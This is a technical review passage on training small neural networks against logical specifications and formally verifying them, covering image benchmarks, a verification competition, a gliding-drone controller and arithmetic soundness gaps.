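A Lagrange multiplier can also replace the fixed weight or GradNorm when balancing a logical loss against the prediction loss. Cooper supports non-differentiable constraints by training the network on a smooth substitute while updating the multiplier from the original constraint. The network could therefore train on QLL's soft loss while the true-or-false formula determines that loss's weight. However, Cooper and property-driven-ml may not install together, because the 2025 paper on Cooper lists support for PyTorch 1.13 to 2.3 and property-driven-ml requires a newer version.

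## Do the trained networks pass when they are checked?

Networks trained against a specification usually do well under attack, and they satisfy the specification more often than networks trained on data alone. Verification results are less favourable. Depending on the requirement and the logic, a verifier proves the property for between 0% and 99% of test cases, and networks that do well under attack do not reliably do well under verification.

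### Results under attack

Two studies trained networks so that their outputs hardly change when an image changes slightly. Flinkow and colleagues did this for their 2025 framework. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) did it with different limits in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*. In the table, delta is the largest permitted change to an output.

| Images and limits | Training | PAcc | CAcc | CSec |
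|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3, delta 0.05 (2025) | Ordinary | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| | DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.4, delta 0.1 (2024) | Ordinary | 99.2% | 79.4% | 0.02% |
| | DL2 | 93.0% | 99.4% | 80.8% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 91.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, epsilon 0.2, delta 0.1 (2024) | Ordinary | 89.8% | 55.8% | 0.02% |
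| | DL2 | 79.2% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 75.2% | 99.6% | 86.9% |

Both logics raise constraint security from almost nothing to at least 58%, but they lower accuracy by 2 to 15 percentage points. It isn't clear from the table which logic is better, because DL2 has the better combination of accuracy and security in the 2025 experiment, while fuzzy logic has much higher security in both 2024 experiments. Neither study reports repeated runs. Both teams used the test images to choose which of the last epochs (passes through the data) to report, so the figures are probably a little too high.

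The 2024 study also compared logics on more structured requirements, including the rule about groups of traffic signs. This test used limits of 0.02 and 0.98 on each group's total probability and allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255. An ordinary network had a constraint security of 63.6%. Training with DL2 raised this to 88.6%, and training with each of four fuzzy logics raised it to between 92.8% and 94.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

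Requirements of the form "if A, then B" gave stranger results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the team used ten of these requirements, such as "if 'cat' gets a probability of at least 0.1, 'dog' must get at least as high a probability as 'frog'".

| Training | PAcc | CAcc | CSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| DL2 | 65.5% | 78.2% | 61.7% |
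| Gödel | 58.9% | 65.1% | 86.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Reichenbach | 13.1% | 99.9% | 13.3% |

The Łukasiewicz network has excellent results except in the first column, accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Those results come from shortcut satisfaction, meaning that the network made the premises false, often by giving the correct label a low probability.

The Gödel row has a different problem: the attack did worse than one random guess. It found a violation in only 14% of cases, while a single random point violated the rules in 35%, so the low figure is not evidence of safety. A likely reason is that the attack maximises the fuzzy loss, which can be high where the rule holds. Suppose "cat" gets 0.09, "dog" 0.01 and "frog" 0.30. The premise is false, so the rule holds. But the fuzzy comparison gives the premise a degree of truth of 0.95 and the conclusion only 0.06,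 so the Gödel loss for the rule is 0.94, close to its maximum. If the attack returns this point, the case counts as secure.

Training with two rules about even and odd digits on MNIST led to a similar trick, without any loss of accuracy. Under the first rule, if the even digits together get a probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the correct label must together get at least three times as much as all the odd digits. The second rule swaps even and odd. The network trained with Reichenbach logic reached 99.9% constraint security, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network, by giving the even digits at least 0.6 for every picture, so that the second rule never applied. (The paper's explanation has even and odd the wrong way round.) Such a network can still recognise a 7. If it gives "7" a probability of 0.25 and each of the five even digits 0.15, it satisfies both rules and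 "7" has the highest probability.

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) had earlier reported quite different results for the same CIFAR-10 rules. The team trained only on data points, without a search, and tried 15 weights for the logical loss by hand. Reichenbach logic raised the share of images that satisfied the rules from 48.7% to 80.5% without reducing accuracy, while DL2 barely helped. When the team later added a search and automatic balancing, Reichenbach's accuracy collapsed and DL2 became the only logic in the table that improved security without losing accuracy. The team concluded in 2024 that looking for a single best logic is probably a mistake, because the result depends on too many other settings.

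### A first check with a verifier

The 2024 study then ran the verifier Marabou on 500 MNIST images, for up to 30 seconds each. The team chose a requirement Marabou could handle: the correct label's score must be at least 3. They trained with an epsilon of 0.4 and verified at that distance and several smaller ones. The table gives the number of images with each outcome.

| Epsilon when verifying | DL2: proved | DL2: counterexample | DL2: timeout | Fuzzy: proved | Fuzzy: counterexample | Fuzzy: timeout |
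|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 498 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 368 | 29 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 157 | 144 | 199 |
| 0.4 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 27 | 266 | 207 |

Constraint security at 0.4 was 100% for both networks, so the attack had missed violations around more than half of the images. It did even worse on the ordinary network, where Marabou found a violation around each of the 500 images but the attack found none in 79.7% of cases.

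Flinkow and colleagues leave timeouts out of their percentages. At an epsilon of 0.4, they report that DL2 satisfied the requirement in 20.5% of cases and fuzzy logic in 9.2%. Out of all 500 images, the proved shares are 14.6% for DL2 and 5.4% for fuzzy logic. If the requirement held in every case that timed out, the shares would be 43.4% and 46.8%, so DL2's lead is uncertain. At an epsilon of 0.2, the reported rates of about 93% fall to 76.8% and 73.6% when all 500 images are counted.

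Even so, an ordinary network satisfied the requirement for only 3 of the 500 images at 0.2. Training for a larger region than necessary therefore seems useful. For example, an engineer who needs a guarantee at 0.2 can train at 0.4. *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, a poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan with the same results, describes the guarantees as significantly lower than the training results suggest.

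The requirement is weak because a network can satisfy it and still change its prediction when the image changes slightly. Adding the same number to all ten scores can lift the correct label's score above 3 without changing the predictions or the prediction loss.

### The 2026 experiments

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues repeated the comparison more carefully. They trained five networks for each combination of requirement and logic, using the same settings for every logic. They then checked the networks by calling Marabou through Vehicle, again with a limit of 30 seconds. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels.

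The next table gives results for four requirements. "Attack" is the share of cases in which an attack found no violation. The attack used the same logic as training, or QLL for the ordinary networks. Figures after "±" are standard deviations over the five networks. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the proved and unknown cases. The softness parameter is 5 for both STL and QLL.

| Requirement | Training | PAcc | Attack | Proved | Unknown | Counterexample |
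|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing not confused with footwear (Fashion-MNIST, epsilon 0.1) | Ordinary | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0 ± 0.0% | 1.8% | 79.2% |
| | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| | STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 25.8 ± 11.9% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2 ± 12.3% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Correct label's score above a threshold (MNIST, epsilon 0.1) | Ordinary | 97.6% | 19.3% | 2.0 ± 1.9% | 14.2% | 83.8% |
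| | DL2 | 97.6% | 100.0% | 24.2 ± 10.3% | 29.2% | 46.6% |
| | STL | 97.5% | 100.0% | 93.4 ± 9.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| | QLL | 97.5% | 100.0% | 93.4 ± 9.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct label scores highest (MNIST, epsilon 0.2) | Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| | Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| | STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
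| | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite faces (dice, epsilon 4/255) | Ordinary | 83.8% | 25.6% | 6.2 ± 6.2% | 5.6% | 88.2% |
| | DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 3.2 ± 3.0% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| | Gödel | 83.4% | 85.8% | 2.9 ± 4.2% | 10.3% | 86.8% |
| | STL | 82.9% | 41.8% | 10.6 ± 9.1% | 4.4% | 85.0% |
| | QLL | 82.5% | 51.5% | 14.7 ± 10.3% | 5.9% | 79.4% |

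QLL has a large lead on the first and third requirements. On the third, it was the only logic with any proved cases on Fashion-MNIST, at 23.2%. Certified training reached a much higher 93.9% for the same requirement on MNIST, at a larger epsilon of 0.3, though with a different network and verifier.

The paper's headline figure for the clothing requirement is 97.4%, while the table gives 87.2%. According to the full results in the paper's appendix, the higher figure comes from QLL with p = 1 and the lower one from p = 5. The other two settings gave 90.4% (p = 2) and 88.0% (p = 10). Most of this variation is due to timeouts. Marabou found counterexamples in only 0.6% of cases at p = 1 and 0.8% at p = 5, but it left 2.0% unresolved at p = 1 and 12.0% at p = 5. The softer setting may simply have produced networks that are quicker to verify. Even QLL's lowest result is well above the best STL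 result, 28.4%.

QLL and STL performed about equally on two of the requirements that Flinkow and colleagues tested, although the paper states that QLL achieved substantially higher verified rates than every competing logic on every requirement. The two logics have identical results for the threshold requirement. It is a single comparison, and they differ only in how they combine comparisons, so they produce the same loss. They are also about equal on a fifth requirement, which appears only in the appendix and forbids the network from reporting two opposite faces of a die. Depending on the setting, Marabou proved this requirement in 70% to 83% of cases for QLL and 71% to 82% for STL. The rates for DL2 and the fuzzy logics were between 12% and 14%, about the same as for ordinary training.

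### Why attack results and proofs differ

For the requirement that the correct label scores highest, the network trained with Gödel logic passed in 94.7% of cases under attack. The verifier proved none of the cases and found counterexamples in 99.6%, so timeouts cannot explain the gap. The attack missed these counterexamples because its search stalls where the fuzzy loss is flat. It found barely more violations than testing random points, where the network passed in 95.3% of cases (its constraint accuracy). Training probably had the same difficulty, since an ordinary network scored almost as well on random points (94.0%). The other three fuzzy logics show the same pattern.

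The threshold requirement gives the clearest evidence about flat losses. For a single comparison, DL2 differs from STL and QLL only in that its loss stops at 0 once the comparison holds. The requirement was proved in 24.2% of cases for DL2 and 93.4% for each of the other two. Even if it held in all of DL2's unknown cases, DL2's share would rise to only 53.4%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a better search from that of the wider margins that STL and QLL reward, which are easier to verify.

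Shadow-lifting explains less than the team suggests. They write that the results confirm its importance because fuzzy logics did worse than the others. But product logic is shadow-lifting too, and it also had no proved cases on MNIST. In the 2024 traffic-sign experiment, the only fuzzy logic with a shadow-lifting "and" came last of the four, although the differences were small. STL and QLL, which did best in 2026, are also the two logics whose losses do not go flat.

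Timeouts matter most for DL2 and STL on the clothing requirement, where they leave more than a third of cases unknown. The true share of cases that pass for DL2 is between 31.0% and 67.6%. Even the top of that range is below QLL's 87.2%, so QLL has the higher average whether or not the unknown cases pass.

An attack can also narrow the range. For the requirement that the correct label scores highest, QLL's share lies between 46% and 76% according to the verifier, but the attack found violations for 32% of the test images. If the images given to Marabou are typical, the share cannot be much above 68%, and the attack must have succeeded on some of the images where the verifier timed out.

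Training itself failed on the last requirement in the table, which is to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. Even with QLL, the attack found violations in about half of the cases, so training had left many that were easy to find. Training did better on the rule that forbids reporting two opposite faces, probably because the network can satisfy it by reporting neither face when it is unsure. The last requirement removes this option, and the network had only 272 photographs to learn from.

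### What five runs can establish

The standard deviations measure how much the result varies when the same training is repeated with different random seeds. Dividing a standard deviation by the square root of five roughly estimates the uncertainty of the average. For the clothing requirement, QLL leads DL2 by 56 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 10 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

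QLL's 14.7% for dice is much less reliable. It is 8.5 points above ordinary training, with an uncertainty of about 5, and 4 points above STL, with an uncertainty of about 6. The test set has only 68 photographs, so QLL's advantage over ordinary training is about six photographs per network. The experiment does not establish that any logic helped with this requirement.

DL2's average of 10.4 ± 21.6% on MNIST poorly represents a typical result. One network must have reached about 46% or more while the other four averaged less than 2%, because five values that can't be negative couldn't otherwise have such a large spread. QLL's average is higher, at 46.0%, but its networks also varied greatly. An engineer who uses either logic for this requirement should train several networks and verify each one.

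The paper reports a proved share of 19.0 ± 0.0% for the five ordinary networks on the clothing requirement, but the zero standard deviation is probably a mistake. It would mean that all five had exactly the same share, even though their constraint security varied by 11 points.

QLL's designers took part in these experiments and describe them as purely demonstrative. The results are good evidence that QLL can beat the other logics on small image networks with a short search, but they provide little evidence about larger networks.

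### What verifiers can handle

Checking larger networks also depends on faster verifiers. The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on common tasks called instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of instances. The tools had at most six hours for each set.

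| Set of instances | Size of the networks | Task |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 instances, 116 seconds each |
| safeNLP | 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | 1,080 boxes around sentences, 20 seconds each |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Pixel changes of up to 1/255, 100 seconds each |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Small pixel changes, 100 seconds each |
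| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | Changes to between one pixel and all of them |

A network's presence in the competition does not mean that the tools could verify it. The share of instances solved is not a typical success rate, because some sets exclude easy cases. The vision transformer instances, for example, leave out images that a simple method could verify and most images where an attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation.

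The winner, α,β-CROWN, resolved 2,575 instances in the main part of the competition, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. It calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this approach. Checking some ACAS Xu properties took days in 2017, whereas the competition allowed less than two minutes.

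Marabou did not compete, so the competition results don't show how it compares with the current leaders. Flinkow and colleagues chose it because it accepts a more general class of properties than some other verifiers. But the clothing requirement consists only of comparisons between outputs, which the competition's format can express. Running α,β-CROWN on the same networks might resolve many of the unknown cases, especially for DL2 and STL.

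Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The competition included a set of instances that all have violations, so any claimed proof is an error. Some of the violations were deliberately hidden from PGD attacks. Under the strictest scoring rule, the organisers counted 62 answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not claim to give sound proofs, gave 55 of these, NeuralSAT 5 and CORA 2.

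The number of incorrect answers depends on how strictly the organisers check counterexamples. Some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another because the machines rounded differently. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of 0.000001, they accepted more counterexamples, and the number rose to 495. SobolBox gave 437 of these incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN gave none with or without the tolerance. The organisers eventually want to require a proof certificate for every claimed proof.

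## What goes wrong on real tasks?

An engineer with a new controller has to supply the data, regions and requirement that an image benchmark already includes. A mistake in any of them can spoil the result before a verifier runs. The gliding drone is the best-documented case, because one team trained networks for it and another team, with some of the same members, tried to verify them.

### The drone

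*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a centimetre-scale drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, which can glide a long way without power. Swarms of such drones could carry weather or pollution sensors. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow a line that drops one metre for every metre forwards. The network receives two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical position. Its single output sets the centre of mass to a value between 0.181 and 0.193, where values above 0.187 pitch the drone down and lower values pitch it up.

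The training data come from a simulator. The team recorded 24 commands from a conventional controller in each of nine descents, which gives 216 examples.

### Sixty-four test cases

Flinkow and colleagues trained separate networks for four requirements:

- Far above: if the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, it must pitch down.
- On course: if it is within 2 metres of the line at a moderate pitch angle, the output must stay between 0.184 and 0.19.
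- Fast descent: if it is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, it must pitch up.
- Smoothness: near the line, the output may change by at most 0.3 times the change in the input.

In the table, the error is the root-mean-square error as a share of the output's range. The numbers in brackets are explained below.

| Requirement | Training | Error | CAcc | CSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
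| Far above | Ordinary | 3.0% | 96.88% (62) | 34.38% (22) |
| | DL2 | 5.5% | 100% (64) | 98.44% (63) |
| | Fuzzy logic | 5.7% | 100% (64) | 98.44% (63) |
| On course | Ordinary | 3.0% | 23.44% (15) | 0% (0) |
| | DL2 | 8.6% | 100% (64) | 95.31% (61) |
| | Gödel, Łukasiewicz or Reichenbach | 9.0% | 100% (64) | 82.81% (53) |
| | Yager | 9.4% | 100% (64) | 85.94% (55) |
| Fast descent | Ordinary | 3.0% | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
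| | DL2 | 10.2% | 100% (64) | 95.31% (61) |
| | Fuzzy logic | 9.7% | 100% (64) | 92.19% (59) |
| Smoothness | Ordinary | 3.0% | 57.81% (37) | 0% (0) |
| | DL2 | 15.4% | 100% (64) | 71.88% (46) |
| | Fuzzy logic | 18.0% | 100% (64) | 93.75% (60) |

For the on-course requirement, DL2 raised constraint security from 0% to 95.31%, while the error nearly tripled. The smoothness requirement reduced accuracy the most. An error of 18% is high, because a network that always returned 0.187 would have an error of 29% if the recorded commands were spread evenly over the range.

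The paper does not give the number of test cases, but every percentage matches a whole number of cases out of 64, shown in brackets. No other total below 128 fits. A test set of 64 is also consistent with holding back 30% of the 216 records for testing, a common share, which would be 64.8. The figures might instead come from a single batch, since the example on PyPI processes 64 inputs at a time. In either case, one test case changes a percentage by 1.6 points.

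Small differences between the logics, such as DL2's two-case lead on the fast-descent requirement, mean little. Yager logic leads the other fuzzy logics by the same margin on the on-course requirement, even though all four should have the same loss there. An output cannot be both below 0.184 and above 0.19, so at least one of the requirement's two comparisons always has a degree of truth of 1. Each of these logics then gives the "and" of the two comparisons the other one's degree of truth. Yager's lead must therefore come from numerical details or chance.

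DL2 led Yager logic by six cases and the others by eight on the on-course requirement, and fuzzy logic led by 14 cases on smoothness. These leads are harder to dismiss, but the test cases come from only nine flights. Each figure also describes only one trained network, so repeating the training could change the order.

### Boxes around a slanted line

The line is slanted, so the original bounds on the height y change with the horizontal position x. Flinkow and colleagues made the bounds constant by taking x from the data point, but their printed definitions allow x to take any value in its range.

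With this change, the data point at x = 20 gives a band of heights from −20 to −18 for fast descent. The data run from x = 0.48 to x = 41.71, so their bands together cover nearly every height. The condition "just above the line" then has almost no effect, so the drone must pitch up whenever it is moving fast and pitching down quickly, even if it is far above the line.

Two requirements can also contradict each other. At x = 15 and y = −10, the drone is 5 metres above the line, and the original wording requires it to pitch down. In the printed version, a data point at x = 20 still requires it to pitch down, but a data point at x = 11 requires a fast-descending drone at the same position to pitch up. Only an output of exactly 0.187 satisfies both. This conflict did not arise because the team trained each network on only one requirement.

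The software may have used narrower boxes than the paper prints. No input can meet the printed speed limit for fast descent, so at least that condition is certainly wrong. Kessler and colleagues apply the same limit to the velocity along the drone's other axis, where it makes sense.

Narrow boxes instead leave out part of the region that the requirement should cover. For example, a box from x = 19.5 to x = 20.5 must start at y = −17.5 to stay at least 2 metres above the line throughout, so it misses a metre of height at its right edge. Smaller boxes leave out less, but it takes more of them to cover the region. Flinkow and colleagues mention a more exact shape, the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents around a set of points, but they reject it because it takes too much computation.

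For this drone, a change of coordinates would remove most of the problem. If d = x + y is the height above the line, "far above" becomes the constant bound d ≥ 2. The search could vary x and d, and the Python class could calculate y = d − x before running the network. Some combinations would put y outside its recorded range, so the engineer would have to exclude them or accept some training on unrealistic positions. This works because all these requirements refer to the same straight line. A curved path or several obstacles would need a different method.

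### What the verifier proved

Kessler and colleagues kept the slanted regions, which the verifier Marabou accepts. Their networks had only 77 weights and offsets, compared with 2,561 in the training study. For each network, they looked for the smallest distance from the line at which Marabou could prove the requirement. In the table, "adversarial" means training that limits how fast the output changes near the data points.

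| Requirement | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when at least this far above the line | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Pitch up when at least this far below the line | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Flinkow and colleagues call these distances useless in practice. Under the input ranges they list, the drone can be at most 45.91 metres above the line and 41.20 metres below it, so the requirements for 46 metres above and 42 metres below hold only because they cover no inputs. Training did help with the first requirement. Its distance of 27 metres covers about 9% of the permitted positions, although a drone that follows its path would never be there.

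The robustness results need the same care. Kessler and colleagues wanted to limit how fast the output may change, but Marabou could not handle the distance between inputs in the formula. They instead capped the total change at a constant, L/epsilon, where epsilon is the size of the cube around a data point. This limit becomes looser as the cube shrinks. With L = 0.01, the output may change by 1 in a cube of size 0.01, and by 1,000 in a cube of size 0.00001. The network's normalised output covers a range of only 1, so neither limit restricts it.

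The team tested 16 combinations of L and epsilon. All data points passed in the ten combinations with a limit of 1 or more. The other six, in which some points failed, are more informative about the networks. With a limit of 0.01 and cubes of size 0.001, 17.0% of points passed for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the adversarially trained one.

An engineer can catch both problems with two quick checks before verification. A program can search for an input that satisfies the precondition, then for a possible output that violates the postcondition. If either search fails, a proof gives no information about the network.

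The most important requirement for an operator is that, after some time, the drone stays close to the line for the rest of the flight. Neither of the team's tools could express this. Marabou does not support differential equations, and CORA, which calculates the set of states a system can reach, works only up to a fixed time. The team instead used CORA to check whether the drone would be within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds. The adversarially trained network passed and the ordinary one failed.

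This is better evidence of useful flight than the Marabou results, but it covers only starting heights between 1.43 and 4.29, with the other five inputs fixed. When the team widened more than one starting range, the calculated set grew until the program crashed. Some successful runs took over eight hours, even with simplified equations. Kessler and colleagues warn that the two networks may differ in how well they fit the data, which could explain part of the result.

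*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes training a controller together with a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that must fall as the system moves. If a verifier proves that the number falls throughout a suitable region, the system settles, and the proof isn't limited to a fixed period of time. The verifier's counterexamples can serve as new training data, and certified training is also possible because α,β-CROWN's bounds are differentiable. For the drone, the verifier would still have to handle the complicated aerodynamic equations that caused trouble in CORA.

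### Missing and conflicting data

Kessler and colleagues describe fast descent as a desirable behaviour "not present in the data". It is missing because the controller that produced the data responds only to the error in height. When the drone is above the line, the controller normally pitches it down, whatever its speed. More flights with the same controller would add few examples of the required behaviour, and probably many that contradict it.

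The two studies' ordinary networks gave opposite results on this requirement. One network violated it at every sampled input, while the verifier proved that the other satisfied it at every distance tried. The results could both be correct, since the networks differ in size and the regions differ too. The data do not determine how a network behaves where there are no examples, so two networks that fit the same flights can behave in opposite ways there.

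Engineers can easily check for conflicts between the requirement and the data before training by counting the records that satisfy the precondition but violate the postcondition. Kessler and colleagues chose the 2-metre threshold for training partly because it left no such records for the requirements on far-above positions and fast descent. If there are conflicts, the engineer has to decide whether the requirement or the data is wrong. The second ACAS Xu property may be a wrong requirement, since the advice it forbids later turned out to be acceptable.

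Yet DL2 training nearly doubled the error for the far-above requirement and more than tripled it for fast descent. The printed boxes are a likely cause, because they extend both requirements to states that the original wording does not constrain. A poor balance between the two losses would have a similar effect.

Sometimes the data exist but are not public. Flinkow and colleagues turned to the drone because the ACAS Xu training data have not been released, even though researchers have used the trained networks as a benchmark since 2017. An engineer could generate substitute data by running one of those networks on random inputs and recording its scores. But these data would include the network's violations, so they would conflict with the requirement where correction matters most. An engineer who has a controller worth imitating can avoid this problem by generating the data in a simulator.

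### Requirements that nobody can write down

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover the inputs a network will encounter in use, but that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. There is a formula for a drone's height above a line, for example, but none for a pedestrian in a photograph. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example. A network that passes is guaranteed to meet the specification for slight changes to the training photographs, but not for a different pedestrian in different light.

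Some useful requirements can be written without defining the objects. The rule about clothing and footwear uses only the labels, and the rule about opposite faces uses the geometry of a die. Such rules forbid certain mistakes, but they still apply only near labelled examples.

Categorical inputs cause a smaller version of the same problem. If a network receives "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, an exact precondition requires the input to be 0 or 1. Each "or" like this makes verification much slower, so engineers commonly allow the whole range from 0 to 1 instead. The verifier may then reject a network because of its output for 0.005, an input value with no meaning. With only a few yes-or-no inputs, an engineer can avoid this by verifying each combination separately, but ten inputs already give 1,024 combinations.

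Language tasks have both difficulties. In the study of text classifiers described earlier, the verifiable epsilon-cubes around a sentence's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) were so small that they probably contained no other sentence's embedding.

One remedy is to draw a box around the embeddings of several rewordings of a sentence. Most of the box may still not correspond to any sentence. If two rewordings differ in all 30 numbers of a short embedding, their box has over a billion corners, and only two are known to be embeddings of sentences. The box could also contain a sentence with a different meaning, and the requirement would be wrong there. The guarantee applies to embeddings, so it covers a new rewording only if the separate model that produces the embeddings maps it inside the box.

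### From real numbers to the running network

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a running network uses rounded arithmetic. This implementation gap can arise from the order of additions alone. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. The ONNX format does not fix the order, and a graphics processor may change it to save time.

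*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers should check the network as deployed. More precise arithmetic during verification does not help, because the deployed network still computes a different function from the one verified. An attacker can exploit this by designing a network that behaves well in its idealised version but misbehaves on particular hardware.

For a network from a trusted source, an engineer can verify a slightly stricter requirement, such as an output of at least 0.1871 instead of 0.187. This helps if the margin is larger than any difference between the outputs of the verified and running networks, but someone still has to establish how large that difference can be. Cordeiro and colleagues also mention software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC, which can examine the code that runs but struggle with large networks. Testing the deployed network on many inputs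 works better at that scale, but it cannot prove that no violation exists.

Quantisation replaces the weights and intermediate results with integers, often 8-bit ones. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers don't overflow, so results are easier to reproduce. But quantisation also changes the network. If an 8-bit output covered 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, only three of its values would lie in the drone's range: 0.1843, 0.1882 and 0.1922. Spreading the steps from 0.181 to 0.193 instead would avoid this.

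A proof about the original network does not apply to the quantised one. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, mainstream verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN are not designed for integers, so the engineer needs a specialised tool such as QEBVerif or Aster. Kessler and colleagues suggest printing the network as an analogue circuit on the drone's body, which may require another approach. Printed components vary, so a proof would have to cover a range of weights as well as a range of inputs.

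### A custom logic with the wrong signs

A mistake in the logic itself can make training work against the requirement. As of June 2026, the example of a user-defined logic in Vehicle's documentation still had the wrong losses for "equals", "not equal" and "not". A few statements whose truth is obvious expose the errors, since 0 should mean true and positive numbers false:

| Statement | True? | Loss should be | Loss in the example |
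|---|---|---|---|
| 5 = 7 | No | Above 0 | −2 |
| 5 ≠ 7 | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| 5 ≠ 5 | No | Above 0 | 0 |
| not (7 ≤ 5) | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| not (5 ≤ 7) | No | Above 0 | 1/0 |

With this version of "equals", the search for the highest loss would find the inputs where two outputs are closest to equal. Training would then push the outputs apart at those inputs, and the loss could keep falling without limit.

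The error can also hide other violations, because "and" adds the losses of its parts. If the first two outputs must be equal and the third must be at most 1, outputs of 2, 7 and 4 violate both parts. The losses are −5 and 3, which add up to −2, so the negative loss from the first part hides the violation of the second.

A user can correct "equals" by removing a minus sign, but "not" has no good correction in this logic. It would have to return 0 for every positive number and something positive for 0. Such a function is flat except for one jump, so it gives training no gradient. DL2 avoids this problem by rewriting the formula, but Vehicle's interface requires "not" to be a function of a number. A user who needs "not" is better off using a logic with signed values, where "not" changes the sign.

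The errors affect only people who copy the example, because Vehicle's built-in logics are separate. Anyone who writes a logic should run a test like the one in the table above and check that the loss falls as a violation shrinks. The Rocq proofs by Affeldt and colleagues give stronger assurance for the logics they cover, but a new logic needs new proofs.

### How far the evidence reaches

Flinkow and colleagues, who build such tools, state that their 2026 experiments do not reflect real applications in the size of the models and data sets or the complexity of the constraints.

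Results can also depend heavily on the exact rule. In an October 2025 talk, Flinkow reported results on dice photographs for a rule that only forbade a network from reporting two opposite faces. A network trained with a new smooth logic passed verification on all 68 photographs, while one trained with DL2 passed on 22 of the 51 that the verifier resolved. The 2026 study used a stricter rule, which required exactly one face from each opposite pair. Under that rule, networks trained with QLL, a logic related to the one in the talk, passed in 14.7% of cases on average, and those trained with DL2 in 3.2%.

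Applications outside image recognition and flight control have begun with small components. Flinkow and colleagues cite work that used hyper-rectangles for security software and for classifiers that accompany large language models. The text networks in the 2025 verification competition had only about 4,000 parameters. A result for such a classifier can support a claim about a filter placed around a language model, but not about the text the model itself writes.

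Size is one obstacle to checking the language model directly. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that specialised verifiers could handle some networks with up to millions of neurons, while proofs done entirely inside a theorem prover had reached networks with a few hundred neurons. Large language models have billions of parameters. A faster verifier would still need a formula for what the model must not write, and Capucci and colleagues say that writing the specification is one of the hard parts of verification even for much smaller networks.

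For an industrial controller, the specification is often the easier part, because engineers already have limits for speeds, distances and temperatures. The drone had such limits, and its network was small enough to verify. The difficulties came from the slanted regions, the missing data and the equations of flight. An engineer can look for all three before training, using the input ranges, the recorded data and a model of the machine.
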